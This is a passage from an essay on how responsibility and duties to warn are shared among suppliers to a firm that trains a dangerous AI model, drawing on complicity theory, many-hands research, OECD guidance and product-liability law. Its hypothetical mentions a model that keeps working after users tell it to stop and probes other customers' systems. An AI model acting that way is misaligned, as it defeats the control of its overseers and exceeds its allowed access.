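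*Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, 2014) tested whether ordinary people draw these distinctions. It reports three online experiments, each with 240 people in the United States. Each participant read one of eight short stories about John, Tom and a cart, so 30 people judged each story. John either pushed the cart, failed to stop it, removed a rock that would have stopped it, or put down a rock that kept Tom from getting out of the way. Each of these four cases had two versions. In one, John knew that Tom would be hurt and could easily have avoided it. In the other, he did not know and nobody could have expected him to.

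When participants had to choose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm", 63% said that John did harm by knowingly removing the rock, but only 20% said so if he was innocent. The second experiment added "enabling harm" as an option, and this was the most common answer in both rock cases, although it beat "doing harm" by only one vote out of 30 when John knowingly removed the rock. It was also the most common answer when John pushed the cart innocently, which suggests that people use "enabling" partly to excuse someone.

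The third experiment asked how far participants agreed, from 1 to 7, that John should compensate Tom.

| What John did | He knew and could easily have avoided it | He could not have known |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the cart | 6.17 | 4.87 |
| Put a rock in Tom's way | 6.00 | 2.60 |
| Removed the rock that would have stopped the cart | 5.87 | 2.50 |
| Did not stop the cart | 4.27 | 2.63 |

Participants treated knowing enablers much like the man who knowingly pushed the cart, and innocent enablers much like innocent bystanders. Of those who were innocent, they thought only the pusher still owed a good deal. If people judge suppliers the same way, they will think that what the host owes depends almost entirely on what it knew, but that the training firm owes something whether or not it knew.

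The stories are very different from a cloud contract, though. Nobody in them freely chooses to use what John provided. The two versions also differ both in what John knew and in how easily he could have avoided the harm, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. The stories also concern compensation, which is not the same as a warning.

### Someone else's free choice

The training firm and the thieves both made free choices between the host's contribution and the robbery. According to an old idea in the law of causation, a free, informed and deliberate act by an adult starts a new causal chain, and people who acted earlier don't count as causes of what follows. This would clear the host of the robbery. But it would also clear the training firm, since the thieves chose to attack, and then nobody who made the model would have to warn the banks.

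The idea works better for the hazard than for the robbery, because the model is dangerous before any thief touches it. The training firm made the hazard, since nobody else's choice comes between its training run and the model. The host supplied the machines, but the firm chose how to use them, so the host enabled the hazard rather than made it.

Someone else's free choice doesn't settle whether the host is answerable. A dictator who buys weapons also chooses freely, and few people would excuse the arms dealer on that ground. Because of that choice, the supplier is answerable for helping someone create the hazard rather than for creating it.

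### Joining a plan

The philosopher Christopher Kutz bases accountability on intention. Under his Complicity Principle, quoted in *Interconnected Blameworthiness* (Collins and de Haan, 2021), anyone who intentionally participates in a wrong others do, or a harm they cause, is accountable for what they do together, however little difference his own part made. To participate, he must do his part of what he sees as a collective project, and the others must see the project in roughly the same way. A getaway driver is accountable for the whole bank robbery even if the gang could have escaped on foot.

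A host that simply fills a rental contract has not joined any shared project. One that regards itself as a partner in building the model has joined that project, but not the robbery. Kutz does not hold participants accountable for unintended consequences that are "beyond the pale of any reasonable collective expectation", but a break-in is hardly that if the firm's own tests showed that the model could carry one out. The partner might then be accountable for the entire hazard and the other host for none of it, even if they supplied identical machines and differed only in how they thought of their work.

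Collins and de Haan think that Kutz's principle often holds people accountable for too much. On his account, a looter who enters shops that others have already broken open answers for as much as the one who ran ahead urging everyone to loot. They would make a person answer for more of what the others did the more the members share intentions, influence one another, and know about each other's intentions and influence. By this standard, a host with an ordinary customer would answer only for its own part, unless it learned what the customer was planning and could influence it, in which case it would also answer for some of the customer's part.

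Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, extends Kutz's principle in the other direction. He thinks knowing participation is enough for blame, even if the participant contributes nothing causally. That may be right about blame, but it isn't a test of who created a hazard. A host whose machines broke down before training began did not help to create the model, even if it was willing to.

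### Guns and food

Philosophers who write about war have thought hard about suppliers, because they have to decide which civilians soldiers may attack. On a traditional view, workers who make guns are legitimate targets but farmers who feed the army are not, because soldiers need guns to fight, whereas they need food to live, like everyone else. In *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War*, Fabre (2009) challenges this distinction on the grounds that a starving army cannot fight, so the farmer contributes to the killing too. She argues that most civilians are still not legitimate targets, because each of them contributes very little.

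A gun is a specific input, made or adapted for one hazardous product or use, while bread is a general input, sold for many uses. Fabre is right that causation alone doesn't distinguish the two. Similarly, an indispensable chip maker and the training firm got the same degree of responsibility on Chockler and Halpern's measure.

But whether an input is specific matters in other ways. A supplier who adapts something to a purpose usually has to learn that purpose, so it can seldom plead ignorance. Adapting the input can also shape the hazard. The contractor who writes graded exercises in breaking into software helps give the model that dangerous ability, whereas the host's machines would have trained a harmless model equally well. Specificity also sets a practical limit on responsibility, because nobody could sell general goods such as bread if sellers had to answer for whatever their customers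 did.

Our host sells a general input. Suppose instead that it designs a data center around this firm's next model, and that its engineers attend the planning meetings. The data center is then specific to the model, but not to the model's ability to rob banks, because the firm could use it to train a model without that ability. So we have to say which hazard we mean before we call an input specific.

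### Whether answerability comes in degrees

The argument that civilians should not be attacked because they contribute little to a war assumes that causal contributions vary in size. Beebee and Kaiserman, in *Causal Contribution in War*, object that people who call a civilian's contribution too "small" or "remote" have no theory of causal contribution, and they propose one. Kaiserman has also argued that a wrongdoer should pay for a loss only in proportion to how much he contributed to causing it. Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, denies that causal contributions vary in size. The legal philosopher Victor Tadros is mostly skeptical that the facts that make one contribution larger than another matter enough morally to change much about what a person is liable to suffer.

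Most of this debate is about whom one may harm in self-defense. A supplier could owe someone a warning even if it is far from morally liable to be attacked.

Collins and de Haan distinguish what a person is to blame for from how much they are to blame for it. A drunk driver who kills someone is to blame for a death, and one who gets home safely is not, but the two may be equally blameworthy. The seriousness of the outcome still limits how much blame a person can deserve. Using numbers they admit are invented, they suggest that someone who joins in stealing a wallet might deserve between 1 and 20 units of blame, and someone who contributes to a genocide between 2,000 and 3,000. Each person's own conduct determines where in the range they fall. By this reasoning, even a minor contributor to a catastrophic hazard could be more to blame than the ringleader of a petty fraud.

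Disclosure is harder to divide among contributors than compensation. Three companies can each pay a third of a bank's losses, but if each gives a third of the warning, the bank may learn nothing it can use. How much a contributor must investigate can depend on its role, but once it finds something the bank needs to know, having a smaller role is a poor reason to disclose less.

### The Lepora–Goodin formula

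Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin asked, among other things, how complicit aid organizations were with the killers who controlled Rwandan refugee camps. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), they sum up their answer in a formula.

Lepora and Goodin first distinguish co-principals from contributors. According to their précis, *On complicity and compromise*, co-principals commit the wrong together, and each bears full responsibility for it. A contributor is complicit in a wrong that someone else, the principal, commits. A householder who gives money to the Boy Scouts contributes to their project without joining the troop. Lepora and Goodin think Kutz overlooks this difference. An online summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, applies the distinction to technology. A researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm contributes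 to the harm others later do with it, whereas consultants who customize and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals.

A contributor can be complicit without wanting the wrong to succeed. In one of the book's examples, a wife pays a doctor a huge sum for drugs to sedate her husband while she sees her lover. The doctor has no interest in her plan and would be delighted if she lost the prescription and had to buy another. He is still complicit because he knows what he is contributing to. A cloud host that collects rent whether or not the model works is in a similar position if it knows its customer is doing wrong.

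The formula CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP) gives how much blame (CB) a complicit act deserves before we ask whether something else justified it.

| Factor | What determines it |
|---|---|
| RF, responsibility | How voluntary the act was; whether the contributor knew, or could and should have known, that it was contributing; and whether it knew, or could and should have known, that the principal's act was wrong |
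| BF, badness | How bad the principal's wrong is |
| CF, contribution | How central the contribution is, including whether the wrong needed it; how close it is to the wrong in the causal chain; whether the contributor can reverse it; when it comes; what part the contributor has in the planning; and how readily it follows the principal's plan |
| SP, shared purpose | How far the contributor's purposes overlap with the wrongdoer's, how strongly it holds them, and how far they guide what it does |

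If the act was involuntary, or the contributor could not have known one of the two things it needed to know, RF is 0 and so is the score. A teller who opens the vault at gunpoint therefore deserves no blame. BF measures the wrong done, not the guilt of the person who did it. In an example Lepora and Goodin discuss, Sam makes Jim shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because he acted freely.

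Suppose now that the training firm recklessly releases its model and that BF is 1. The host has an RF of 0.8, a CF of 0.5 and an SP of 0, so it scores 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.40. An investor has the same RF, but a CF of 0.2 and an SP of 0.5, so it scores 0.16 from the first term and 0.40 from the second, for a total of 0.56. The investor therefore scores as more to blame than the host, although it contributed less than half as much.

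Most of the investor's score comes from the second term, which leaves out badness. If the firm's wrong were trivial, with a BF of 0.1, the host's score would fall to 0.04 but the investor's only to 0.416. This is hard to defend, because sharing a plan to poison people is surely worse than sharing a plan to overcharge them, even if someone who shares a bad purpose may deserve blame for that alone. The second term also ignores the size of the contribution. A person who held a single share, with a CF of 0.001 and the same SP as the investor, would score slightly higher than the host.

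One way to fix the formula is to multiply its second term by BF. The host and the investor then still score 0.40 and 0.56 for the serious wrong, and both scores shrink in proportion for the trivial one. Another way is to treat shared purpose as something that makes a contribution worse, so that CB = RF × BF × CF × (1 + SP). The host then scores 0.40 and the investor 0.24, so their order reverses. The facts about the two companies are the same in both versions and only the formula differs, so I would trust the list of factors more than the total score. Lepora and Goodin offer the formula as an aid to decisions, and a reviewer for *Ethics & International Affairs* calls the framework "a bit clunky" but helpful.

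The investor's SP of 0.5 needs explaining too, since neither the investor nor the training firm wanted anyone to rob a bank. Both wanted a capable and profitable model, which isn't wrong in itself. Lepora and Goodin have in mind contributors who approve of the wrong and share the wrongdoer's wrongful purposes. On that reading, the investor's SP is 0 and its score falls to 0.16, well below the host's. SP is higher only if the investor shares a wrongful purpose, such as releasing the model before a rival's without finishing the safety tests. An investor shares that purpose if it insists on a launch date that leaves no time for testing, but not if it merely hopes the company does well.

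### "Someone else would have supplied it"

A supplier's most natural defense is that it was replaceable, and the strongest version of this defense is that refusing would achieve nothing. Suppose three other hosts have idle machines, charge the same price and would sign a contract tomorrow. If our host refuses, the firm trains the same model a day later. The refusal protects nobody and costs the host its revenue, so it seems pointless to demand it. Refusing could even increase the danger if the next host is less careful about misuse.

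Barry answers a similar argument with an example in which ten people separately dump waste into a river and poison Sally. The waste from any five would have killed her, so none of the ten made a difference. If one of them offered this as an excuse, Barry says, "we would rightly scoff". The comparison is imperfect because all ten polluters acted, whereas the three other hosts would have acted but didn't. In a closer example of Barry's, Jill shoots Bob, and Andy would have hit him if she had missed. Jill has still harmed Bob, and Andy's readiness to shoot doesn't count in her favor.

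*An ethical defense of safer supply* draws on work by Timothy Kirschenheiter and John Corvino for a case about a supplier. Pat murders Zed with a gun that Red sold Pat for that purpose. Red is complicit because Red supplied the gun, even though Pat could have bought one elsewhere or used a kitchen knife. If being replaceable were a complete excuse, each of the four hosts could use it, and no host would have to answer for a model trained on its machines.

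The defense that a contribution made no difference has some force. In a case from *Being implicated*, Adam pours paint solvent into a lake, knowing that it contains a toxin. A reliable source has told a crowd of other people that the solvent is harmless, and they pour in enough to kill the fish many times over. Adam's small amount makes no difference. It seems fair to resent his recklessness, but odd to hold the death of the fish against him. A contributor that made no difference may likewise have less to answer for if the other contributors were all innocent.

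In Lepora and Goodin's framework, a contribution is essential if the wrong depends on it in every suitably nearby possible world, and potentially essential if the wrong depends on it along some paths but not others. A back-up assassin is potentially essential, because the first one might miss. Having substitutes can therefore lower a host's CF without making it zero.

Replaceability is a good argument about whether a host should refuse a contract, but a weaker one about whether the host is answerable after accepting it. It is weaker still against a duty to disclose, because another company could have supplied the machines but could not have reported what this host's staff saw. If the staff noticed the model trying to get into other customers' systems, they may be the only outsiders who know, and the relevant question is then whether somebody else would have given the warning.

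### Owing a warning without being to blame

Complicity requires a wrong. Suppose the training firm tested its model carefully, restricted access to it and told the banks what it had found. The firm may then have done nothing wrong, and if so, none of its suppliers is complicit. But the model can still break into banks, and the firm still has to warn people if it learns something new, just as Mel had to call about the brakes. A measure of complicity therefore can't tell us who has the creator-level disclosure duty.

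Participants in the third cart experiment asked much more of the innocent pusher than of the innocent enablers. Nobody has tested whether they would say the same about warnings, but if they would, then a blameless creator has a special duty that a blameless enabler lacks. Collins and de Haan also allow that people may have obligations because of a harm their group caused, even where blame would be inappropriate.

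Complicity can still give a contributor a reason to speak up. In *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024) apply Lepora and Goodin's account to a hypothetical fertility clinic that advertises extra treatments with little evidence behind them and encourages its doctors to use them routinely. A doctor who knowingly goes along is complicit and owes a meaningful response. She might challenge the practice, reduce her own part in it, or be open about her role while raising her concerns. A colleague who never uses the treatments but keeps quiet about them does not contribute causally, yet Stanbury and colleagues think he too may have some responsibility to act.

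A cloud host that knew its customer was about to release a dangerous model recklessly would be in much the same position as the first doctor. It might have to question the customer, refuse further help or tell a regulator, but it would not have to take over the training firm's continuing duty to investigate.

### Four questions for every contributor

To work out what a contributor owes, we can first ask whether it has design control. This should matter most, because design control distinguishes the party that made the model from everyone else whose input was indispensable. Our host has no design control. A contributor that could set the training goals or veto the release would share in creating the hazard, however its contract described its role.

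A contributor that makes or adapts an input for a dangerous ability is closer to being a creator, because it helped to shape that ability and could hardly avoid knowing about it. Product liability law has a related test, substantial participation, for suppliers that help integrate their part into the design of the finished product. A contributor that sells the same thing to everybody is usually an enabler at most.

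What a supplier knows that the public cannot know determines whether it has anything to disclose, though this knowledge doesn't make it a creator. In the cart experiments, knowledge also seems to have accounted for much of the difference in what enablers owed. An assessment of a contributor's knowledge should include what it could and should have found out. Otherwise a host would have an incentive to make sure its staff never looked.

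Whether the contributor could be replaced matters least, and mainly because it indicates how much bargaining power the contributor has. A host with many competitors can't insist on much, but one that owns the only machines large enough for the job can ask to see the safety tests before it signs. If it doesn't ask, it will have a harder time explaining why.

The host we began with has no control over the model's design, sells a general input, knows little beyond what has been publicly reported, and could be replaced by any of three competitors. Unless its staff come across something alarming, it owes the public little more than any other company does. If it had instead built the data center for this one model, received the confidential test results and had no competitor, it still would not have designed the model, but it could no longer claim to have only an ordinary company's duties to the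 public.

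## How a duty shared by many contributors gets lost or assigned

If the cloud host's staff come across something alarming, they could warn the banks, but they might assume the training firm has already done so, or their contract might forbid it. Even if the host, the firm and a data supplier all have a duty to the public, all three can stay silent, each with an excuse that sounds reasonable on its own.

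### Blaming the top and blaming everyone

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands when writing about government, where many officials contribute to each decision. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he argued that people usually respond to the problem by blaming either whoever is in charge or the whole organization. He thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility.

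Thompson (2014) observes in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that a leader who announces that he takes full responsibility typically suffers little for it, and the announcement often ends the search for the people who made the mistakes. After an attack on a bank, the head of the firm that trained the model could apologize in the same way, and nobody would learn that the company hosting the model had noticed odd traffic months earlier. Blaming the whole organization either treats all its members as equally guilty or excuses them all, whatever each did.

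Thompson prefers to look for individuals. On his account, a person is responsible for an outcome insofar as he helped to cause it, unless he acted under compulsion or in ignorance. Ignorance is often a poor excuse, because some mistakes are so common in organizations that any competent official should expect them. Responsible individuals are also easier to identify when the outcome is described narrowly. In April 2010 an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico exploded, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly 5 million barrels of oil. Perhaps no single person caused all the environmental damage, but particular supervisors ignored early warnings that key safety equipment might fail. Similarly, it is easier to find out who failed to pass on a test result than to say who is responsible for a cyberattack.

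Even so, Thompson thinks the harm from such disasters exceeds what we can fairly blame individuals for. Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers, Sjoerd Zwart and their co-authors define the problem of many hands by this shortfall. According to *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, their definition is that the problem occurs when we can reasonably hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any of its members responsible.

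This is different from failing to find the culprit. If the banks heard nothing because an engineer hid the test results, a good investigation would find her. But if everyone passed on what their contracts required, and no contract required enough, there is no culprit, and the only remedy is to write better duties for next time.

Contributors to a frontier model also form less of a collective than a government department does. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* makes this point about automated cars, which often come from scattered networks of companies with no clear hierarchy. A minister can order his officials to report to him, but Anthropic has no authority over TSMC.

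Helen Nissenbaum (1996) applied Thompson's idea to computing in *Accountability in a computerized society*, which described four barriers to accountability: many hands, the belief that bugs are inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies owning software while disclaiming liability for it. The barriers reinforce one another. If everybody accepts that all software has bugs, none of the many people who worked on a program has to explain a particular one. A training firm can make a similar excuse by saying that surprising abilities just emerge from training.

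One of Nissenbaum's examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed or injured patients at six locations in the 1980s. Each hospital had seen only its own accidents. Fritz Hager, a physicist at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, helped expose the fault by working out how to reproduce it.

### How a warning gets lost

The same thing could happen with a frontier model. Suppose a data contractor knows that its exercises taught the model to break into the gateway software that many banks use. The cloud host knows that a faulty setting lets some jobs on its machines reach the internet. The training firm knows that the model sometimes continues a task after its users tell it to stop.

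None of these facts is very alarming alone, because the contractor's exercises ran on dummy systems, the host finds faulty settings every week, and a model that won't stop is only a nuisance inside a sealed test. But somebody who knew all three would call the banks that afternoon.

The contractor may never realize it has anything to report. If it does worry, it may assume the firm has already spoken to the banks, since the firm has a much larger staff and all its test results. The firm may assume the host has fixed the setting. The host's contract may forbid it to discuss a customer's work with outsiders, and then it can't even ask the contractor what the exercises were about.

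Adding contributors makes a warning more likely if they all know the whole danger, but much less likely if each knows only one necessary part of it. Suppose each of three companies has an even chance of telling the banks what it knows, whatever the others do. If each knows the whole danger, the banks are warned unless all three stay silent, so the chance of a warning is 7/8. If each knows a different fact and the banks need all of them, every company must speak, and the chance is 1/8. With seven companies, the chances are 127/128 and 1/128.

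A company's willingness to warn the public depends on whether others might do so. Suppose a company would give a warning 90% of the time if it alone knew of a hazard, but only 50% of the time if two others also knew. If all three behaved this way and decided independently, the chance of at least one warning would be 87.5%, so informing the two extra companies would make the public slightly less safe.

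### Experiments on groups

Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech studied how groups affect people's willingness to do harm in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). Participants could take money and have a mouse killed, or give up the money and save the mouse. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if any member took the money.

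A significantly larger share of participants agreed to the killing in the groups. A member's refusal could save the mice only if the other seven refused too. If each of the seven has a 50% chance of refusing, the chance that they all refuse is 1/128. Participants' beliefs about whether their own choice would matter explained much of the result. Falk and his colleagues found the same effect in a second experiment with a charity instead of mice.

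This experiment resembles the case in which each company knows only part of the danger, because one uncooperative party is enough to defeat everybody else. In that case, a company that doubts the others will speak has an excuse to stay silent. But if each company knows the whole danger, its warning matters only when all the others stay silent, so the same doubt gives it a reason to speak.

In *Spreading the blame* (2010), Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado studied how people judge the members of a group after the group's result is known. Participants counted triangles in complicated diagrams alongside three computer players, and after each round they said how responsible each player was for the team's result. Three sets of participants each had a different rule for combining the players' answers into a team result, and their judgments varied with the rule. Chockler and Halpern's degree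 of responsibility fitted the judgments better than the other models Gerstenberg and Lagnado compared.

If people judge companies in the same way, they will be lenient when each company holds only a fragment of the knowledge. If six companies stay silent when the banks need to hear from all of them, five others would have to change before any one company's silence made the difference, so each scores 1/6. Each would score 1 if a single warning had been enough. Contributors who divide up their knowledge thoroughly could therefore each expect only a small share of the blame, as each participant in the mouse experiment had only a small share of the decision.

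Laboratory groups are only a rough guide to companies in a supply chain. The participants in the mouse experiment all faced the same choice and knew exactly how their choices would combine. A chip maker and a data contractor have different information and incentives, and often neither knows what the other's information would add. Companies can also talk to each other, write contracts and remember who let them down, which might make them more reliable than strangers. On the other hand, they have much more money at stake, and many people inside a company may already have handled a decision before it reaches anyone outside. The experiments give good reason to expect some diffusion of responsibility, but they don't provide enough evidence to estimate how often a cloud provider would stay silent.

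### What AI engineers say

*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) gives more direct evidence, from interviews with 27 people who build AI systems. The interviewees included employees of eight companies ranging from small startups to multinationals, four researchers at three universities, and seven open-source contributors.

The participants usually acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they often thought dealing with it was somebody else's job. One compared himself to the maker of a machine that makes pipe, which a customer then uses for gun barrels. An engineer who had assembled a translation demo from existing parts would not take full responsibility for the open-source framework it was built on, and thought final responsibility lay with whichever client deployed the service. Another, whose company made virtual reality software for defense clients,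 was relieved that program managers kept him away from the users.

Widder and Nafus trace this attitude partly to modularity, which means dividing software into parts that people can work on without knowing what is inside the others. Modularity makes large programs manageable, but it also teaches engineers that good colleagues keep to their own modules. Thompson complained that the official report on the September 11 attacks switched to the passive voice when describing officials' failure to share information. Widder and Nafus noticed their participants doing the same when describing decisions they could have made differently.

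The person with the relevant evidence was sometimes not the one assigned to complete the ethics assessment. One user experience researcher thought he might be better placed to do it than an engineer because he talked to customers, but it was not his role. Some teams gave such paperwork to contractors. Several participants also had no way of finding out where their software ended up, and one said he very much wanted to know.

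One engineer did look at the videos from a client that wanted software for what it called "object tracking". They showed garment workers whose day ran from six in the morning to nine at night, and she realized that the system would report people for taking a break. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client went away. Widder and Nafus suggest that she may have been the only person who inspected the data. If the client took its videos to another supplier, that supplier would have had to discover the problem again.

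The sample was small, came partly from the researchers' existing contacts and included only one woman. The interviews took place before ChatGPT's release and concerned ordinary AI products more than models that can break into banks. Still, they show that real engineers give the excuses in the bank example. Nearly half the participants brought up privacy laws or similar rules, which suggests that people pay more attention to a harm once someone has given them a definite duty to address it.

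### Three ways to assign the duty

One arrangement makes every contributor owe the whole duty. A host that knows everything the training firm knows then cannot excuse itself by blaming the firm. But in the example with three fragments, the contractor would have to investigate the entire model, including machines it has never seen and tests it has no right to read. Few contributors could comply, and it is hard to blame anybody much for breaking a rule that everybody breaks.

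Alternatively, each contributor could answer only for its own part. People would then report what they are best placed to know, which suits the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed. This works well for a poisoned dataset or a faulty chip, but no contributor would answer for a danger that arises only from a combination of parts. The contractor could report truthfully on its exercises, the host on its settings and the firm on its stopping tests. All three would have done their duty, and the banks would still have no warning. Van de Poel and his colleagues describe this gap.

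The remaining option is for one party to speak for all, using information from the others. The training firm is the natural choice because it controls the design and can test whether three facts that seem harmless separately are alarming together. But the contractor cannot be expected to recognize which of its many routine facts matters, so the firm has to ask specific questions, such as which kinds of software the exercises covered. Suppliers need to answer even if the answers seem harmless.

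| Who owes the warning | A contributor knows the whole danger | The danger appears only when someone combines the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in full | Several companies could give it, but each may wait for the others | Each has to investigate the whole model, which most cannot do |
| Each, for its own part | The banks hear about it only if the danger lies in that contributor's part | Everyone can comply while the banks hear nothing |
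| One speaker, whom the rest inform | The banks hear about it if the speaker passes it on | The speaker can put the facts together, if it asks for them and is willing to publish |

A single speaker may prefer not to speak. A training firm earns money from the model it would be warning people about. Thompson found the same conflict of interest behind the oil spill, because the main US agency that regulated offshore drilling also had the job of promoting it. He recommends giving such tasks to separate bodies and naming individual overseers in advance, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail.

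His discussion of the 2007 financial crisis suggests another safeguard. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to nearly worthless ones. The US Senate adopted a proposal to have an independent board choose the agency, but the final law omitted it. An independent body could likewise choose who tests a frontier model.

Overseers may need overseers of their own, as Thompson admits, and this chain has no obvious end. A deadline is a simpler safeguard. The training firm would have the main duty, but if it has done nothing within, say, two weeks of a supplier's warning about a serious danger, the supplier should go to a regulator or to the people at risk. The supplier's contract should allow this.

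### The OECD's guidance for AI companies

Governments have tried to divide responsibility along the whole supply chain. In February 2026 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which is based on work by an expert group of over 100 representatives from governments, companies, workers' organizations and civil society. The guidance is voluntary, unlike the statutes that impose disclosure duties on particular companies.

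The OECD sorts companies into three groups by what they do. Group 1 supplies inputs and includes investors, cloud providers, makers of hardware such as chips, and providers of data, code and evaluation methods. Group 2 designs, builds, tests, deploys or operates AI systems, so it includes every firm that trains AI models. Group 3 uses AI in its own business, as a bank might.

A company with several roles, such as Google, belongs to more than one group. Individual engineers are not in any group, because the guidance is for enterprises.

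All three groups follow the same six steps, which the OECD illustrates with examples. For a cloud host whose customer is a training firm, the steps would mean roughly the following.

| Step | What the host would do |
|---|---|
| 1. Put responsible conduct into policies and management | Make senior managers responsible for AI risks and tell customers what it expects of them |
| 2. Identify and assess harms | Find out which customers develop AI, what they are building and what could go wrong |
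| 3. Stop, prevent and reduce harms | Change its own conduct where necessary and use its bargaining power over the customer |
| 4. Track the results | Check periodically whether the customer has done what it promised |
| 5. Communicate | Publish its policies, the significant risks it has found and what it has done about them |
| 6. Help to repair harm | Provide or cooperate in a remedy if it caused or contributed to the harm, and otherwise press the customer to do so |

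In the second step, a supplier that considers a customer high-risk has reason to look for dangers, so it should ask the customer directly which significant ones it has found, how it ranked them and what it plans to do about them. If the customer won't answer, the supplier can turn to academic studies and other outside assessments while it continues to press for disclosure.

In the fifth step, a company should publish, among many other things, how it handles serious incidents, which risks it has identified, what it has done or plans to do about them and by when, and what its AI systems can and cannot do. If it causes or contributes to a notable risk, it should also give the people affected all the information relevant to them, in good time. This is close to the disclosure duty a creator would have, but it also covers some contributors.

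Confidentiality limits what companies have to share. Under a note to the guidance, they need not disclose information that may endanger their competitive position, unless investors need it to make a fully informed decision and avoid being misled. The note makes no similar exception for a bank that needs the information to avoid a break-in. The OECD still expects companies to make a good-faith effort to communicate despite confidentiality, and suggests sharing information privately with trusted industry bodies when they cannot publish it. Private sharing may sometimes be better than publication when the information concerns a dangerous capability.

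### Cause, contribute or directly linked

How much a company must do also depends on its involvement in the harm. Under the OECD's three grades of involvement, a company can cause a harm, contribute to it, or be directly linked to it through a business relationship. The grades also apply to potential harms. According to the OECD glossary, they also appear in the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

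A company that causes harm must stop and repair it. One that contributes to harm must stop contributing, repair its share, and use its influence to reduce the remaining risk. A company that is only directly linked to it must use its influence on the business partner responsible. Contributing includes making it easier for someone else to do harm or giving them an incentive to, but the contribution must be substantial.

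In one of the OECD's scenarios, Company X designs software that monitors workers and flags those who often criticize their employer. It builds in too few safeguards and sells the software to Company A, whose record makes misuse likely. Company A uses it to find and dismiss workers organizing a union. In this case, Company X has contributed to the harm. If it instead gives the software to a university for a productivity study, and the university secretly uses it to monitor its own staff, Company X has not contributed, because it had no particular reason to expect this.

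What a company does after discovering a problem can change its grade of involvement. Company Y buys images for a cancer detector from Company B, whose workers suffer psychological harm from labeling graphic pictures. Company Y is directly linked to that harm, but if it keeps buying and does nothing, it may become a contributor. By the same reasoning, a cloud host that had no warning signs would at most be directly linked to a customer's dangerous model. If the host then learned that the customer was ignoring the danger and kept renting machines to them as before, it could become a contributor.

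None of these scenarios involves a chip maker, cloud provider or investor whose customer builds something dangerous, so those companies have to work out their own grade, and they have an obvious interest in choosing the lowest one.

The OECD mostly makes each company answer for its own part. Each "should do its part" and should not have its responsibility shifted to others. The OECD recognizes that two AI systems can be harmless separately and dangerous together, and it tells training firms to consult outsiders and gather reports about risks. But it doesn't require suppliers to send those firms facts that look harmless. The contractor in the bank example would have no significant risk to publish, and the firm might never hear about the gateway software.

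The guidance also lets companies save effort by concentrating on "control points", the few businesses that deal with many others, such as chip manufacturers and makers of foundation models. If a control point checks for risks properly, its business partners need not repeat all of its checks. This is sensible, since thousands of companies cannot all audit one another. But if the host, the investors and the banks all rely on the training firm's review, any risk it missed may go unnoticed.

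### What critics say

The civil-society group OECD Watch, which reviewed the guidance before publication, welcomes its emphasis on consulting the people AI affects but regrets that it does not list the wide range of harms AI can do. It also criticizes the OECD for not warning about repressive governments that misuse AI and for not explaining where other AI standards and laws fall short.

The OECD deliberately left out a list of harms so that the guidance would stay useful as risks changed. Freshfields' *OECD Publishes Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) notes that companies must therefore set their own priorities. This may not matter much for a training firm that already tests for cyberattacks, but a chip maker that has never thought about them could complete all six steps without considering them.

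The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, is harsher. It says such frameworks give big technology companies "plausible deniability" while their subcontractors' workers bring labor complaints in Kenyan courts. It also objects that one of the notes excludes some of the worst harms from the guidance's scope. That note refers readers to separate OECD guidance on minerals and electronics manufacturing, so the OECD has not ignored those harms altogether. But a company that reads only the AI guidance could trace its responsibilities back only as far as the chip factory.

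The OECD cannot fine a company for ignoring the guidance, but anyone can complain to a National Contact Point. Governments set up these offices to promote the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies and help resolve disputes about them. The offices offer mediation, can make recommendations and must issue a final statement. OECD Watch encourages civil-society groups to use the new guidance in such complaints. A complaint against a cloud provider could lead someone other than the provider to consider whether the provider had contributed to a harm or was only linked to it.

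## What liability law asks of those who supply parts

An OECD contact point can only mediate and recommend, but a court can order a supplier to pay damages. American courts have long heard claims against suppliers of parts and materials, and they have usually declined to hold a company that made a valve or a drum of resin liable for the machine somebody else built with it.

### The component-parts rule

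The standard statement of the rule is section 5 of the Third Restatement's volume on product liability, published in 1998. It makes the seller of a component liable for harm from the finished product in two situations. In the first, a defect in the component causes the harm. In the second, the seller substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, and the integration creates a defect in the product that causes the harm.

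Suppose a company sells an ordinary electric motor to a firm that builds hedge trimmers without guards. If bad wiring in the motor starts a fire, the motor company is liable. If the trimmer cuts someone because it has no guard, only the trimmer's maker is liable. But if the motor company's engineers helped design the trimmer and left no room for a guard, the motor company could also be liable for the cut, even though its motor works perfectly.

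Section 5 spares other suppliers because, according to its commentary, they would otherwise have to become expert in products they had no role in developing and second-guess a buyer that is already responsible for the whole. Under the commentary, substantial participation can mean designing a part to perform specifically in one product, helping change the product to accept the part, or playing a large role in choosing which part to use. Building a part to the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice about it is not enough.

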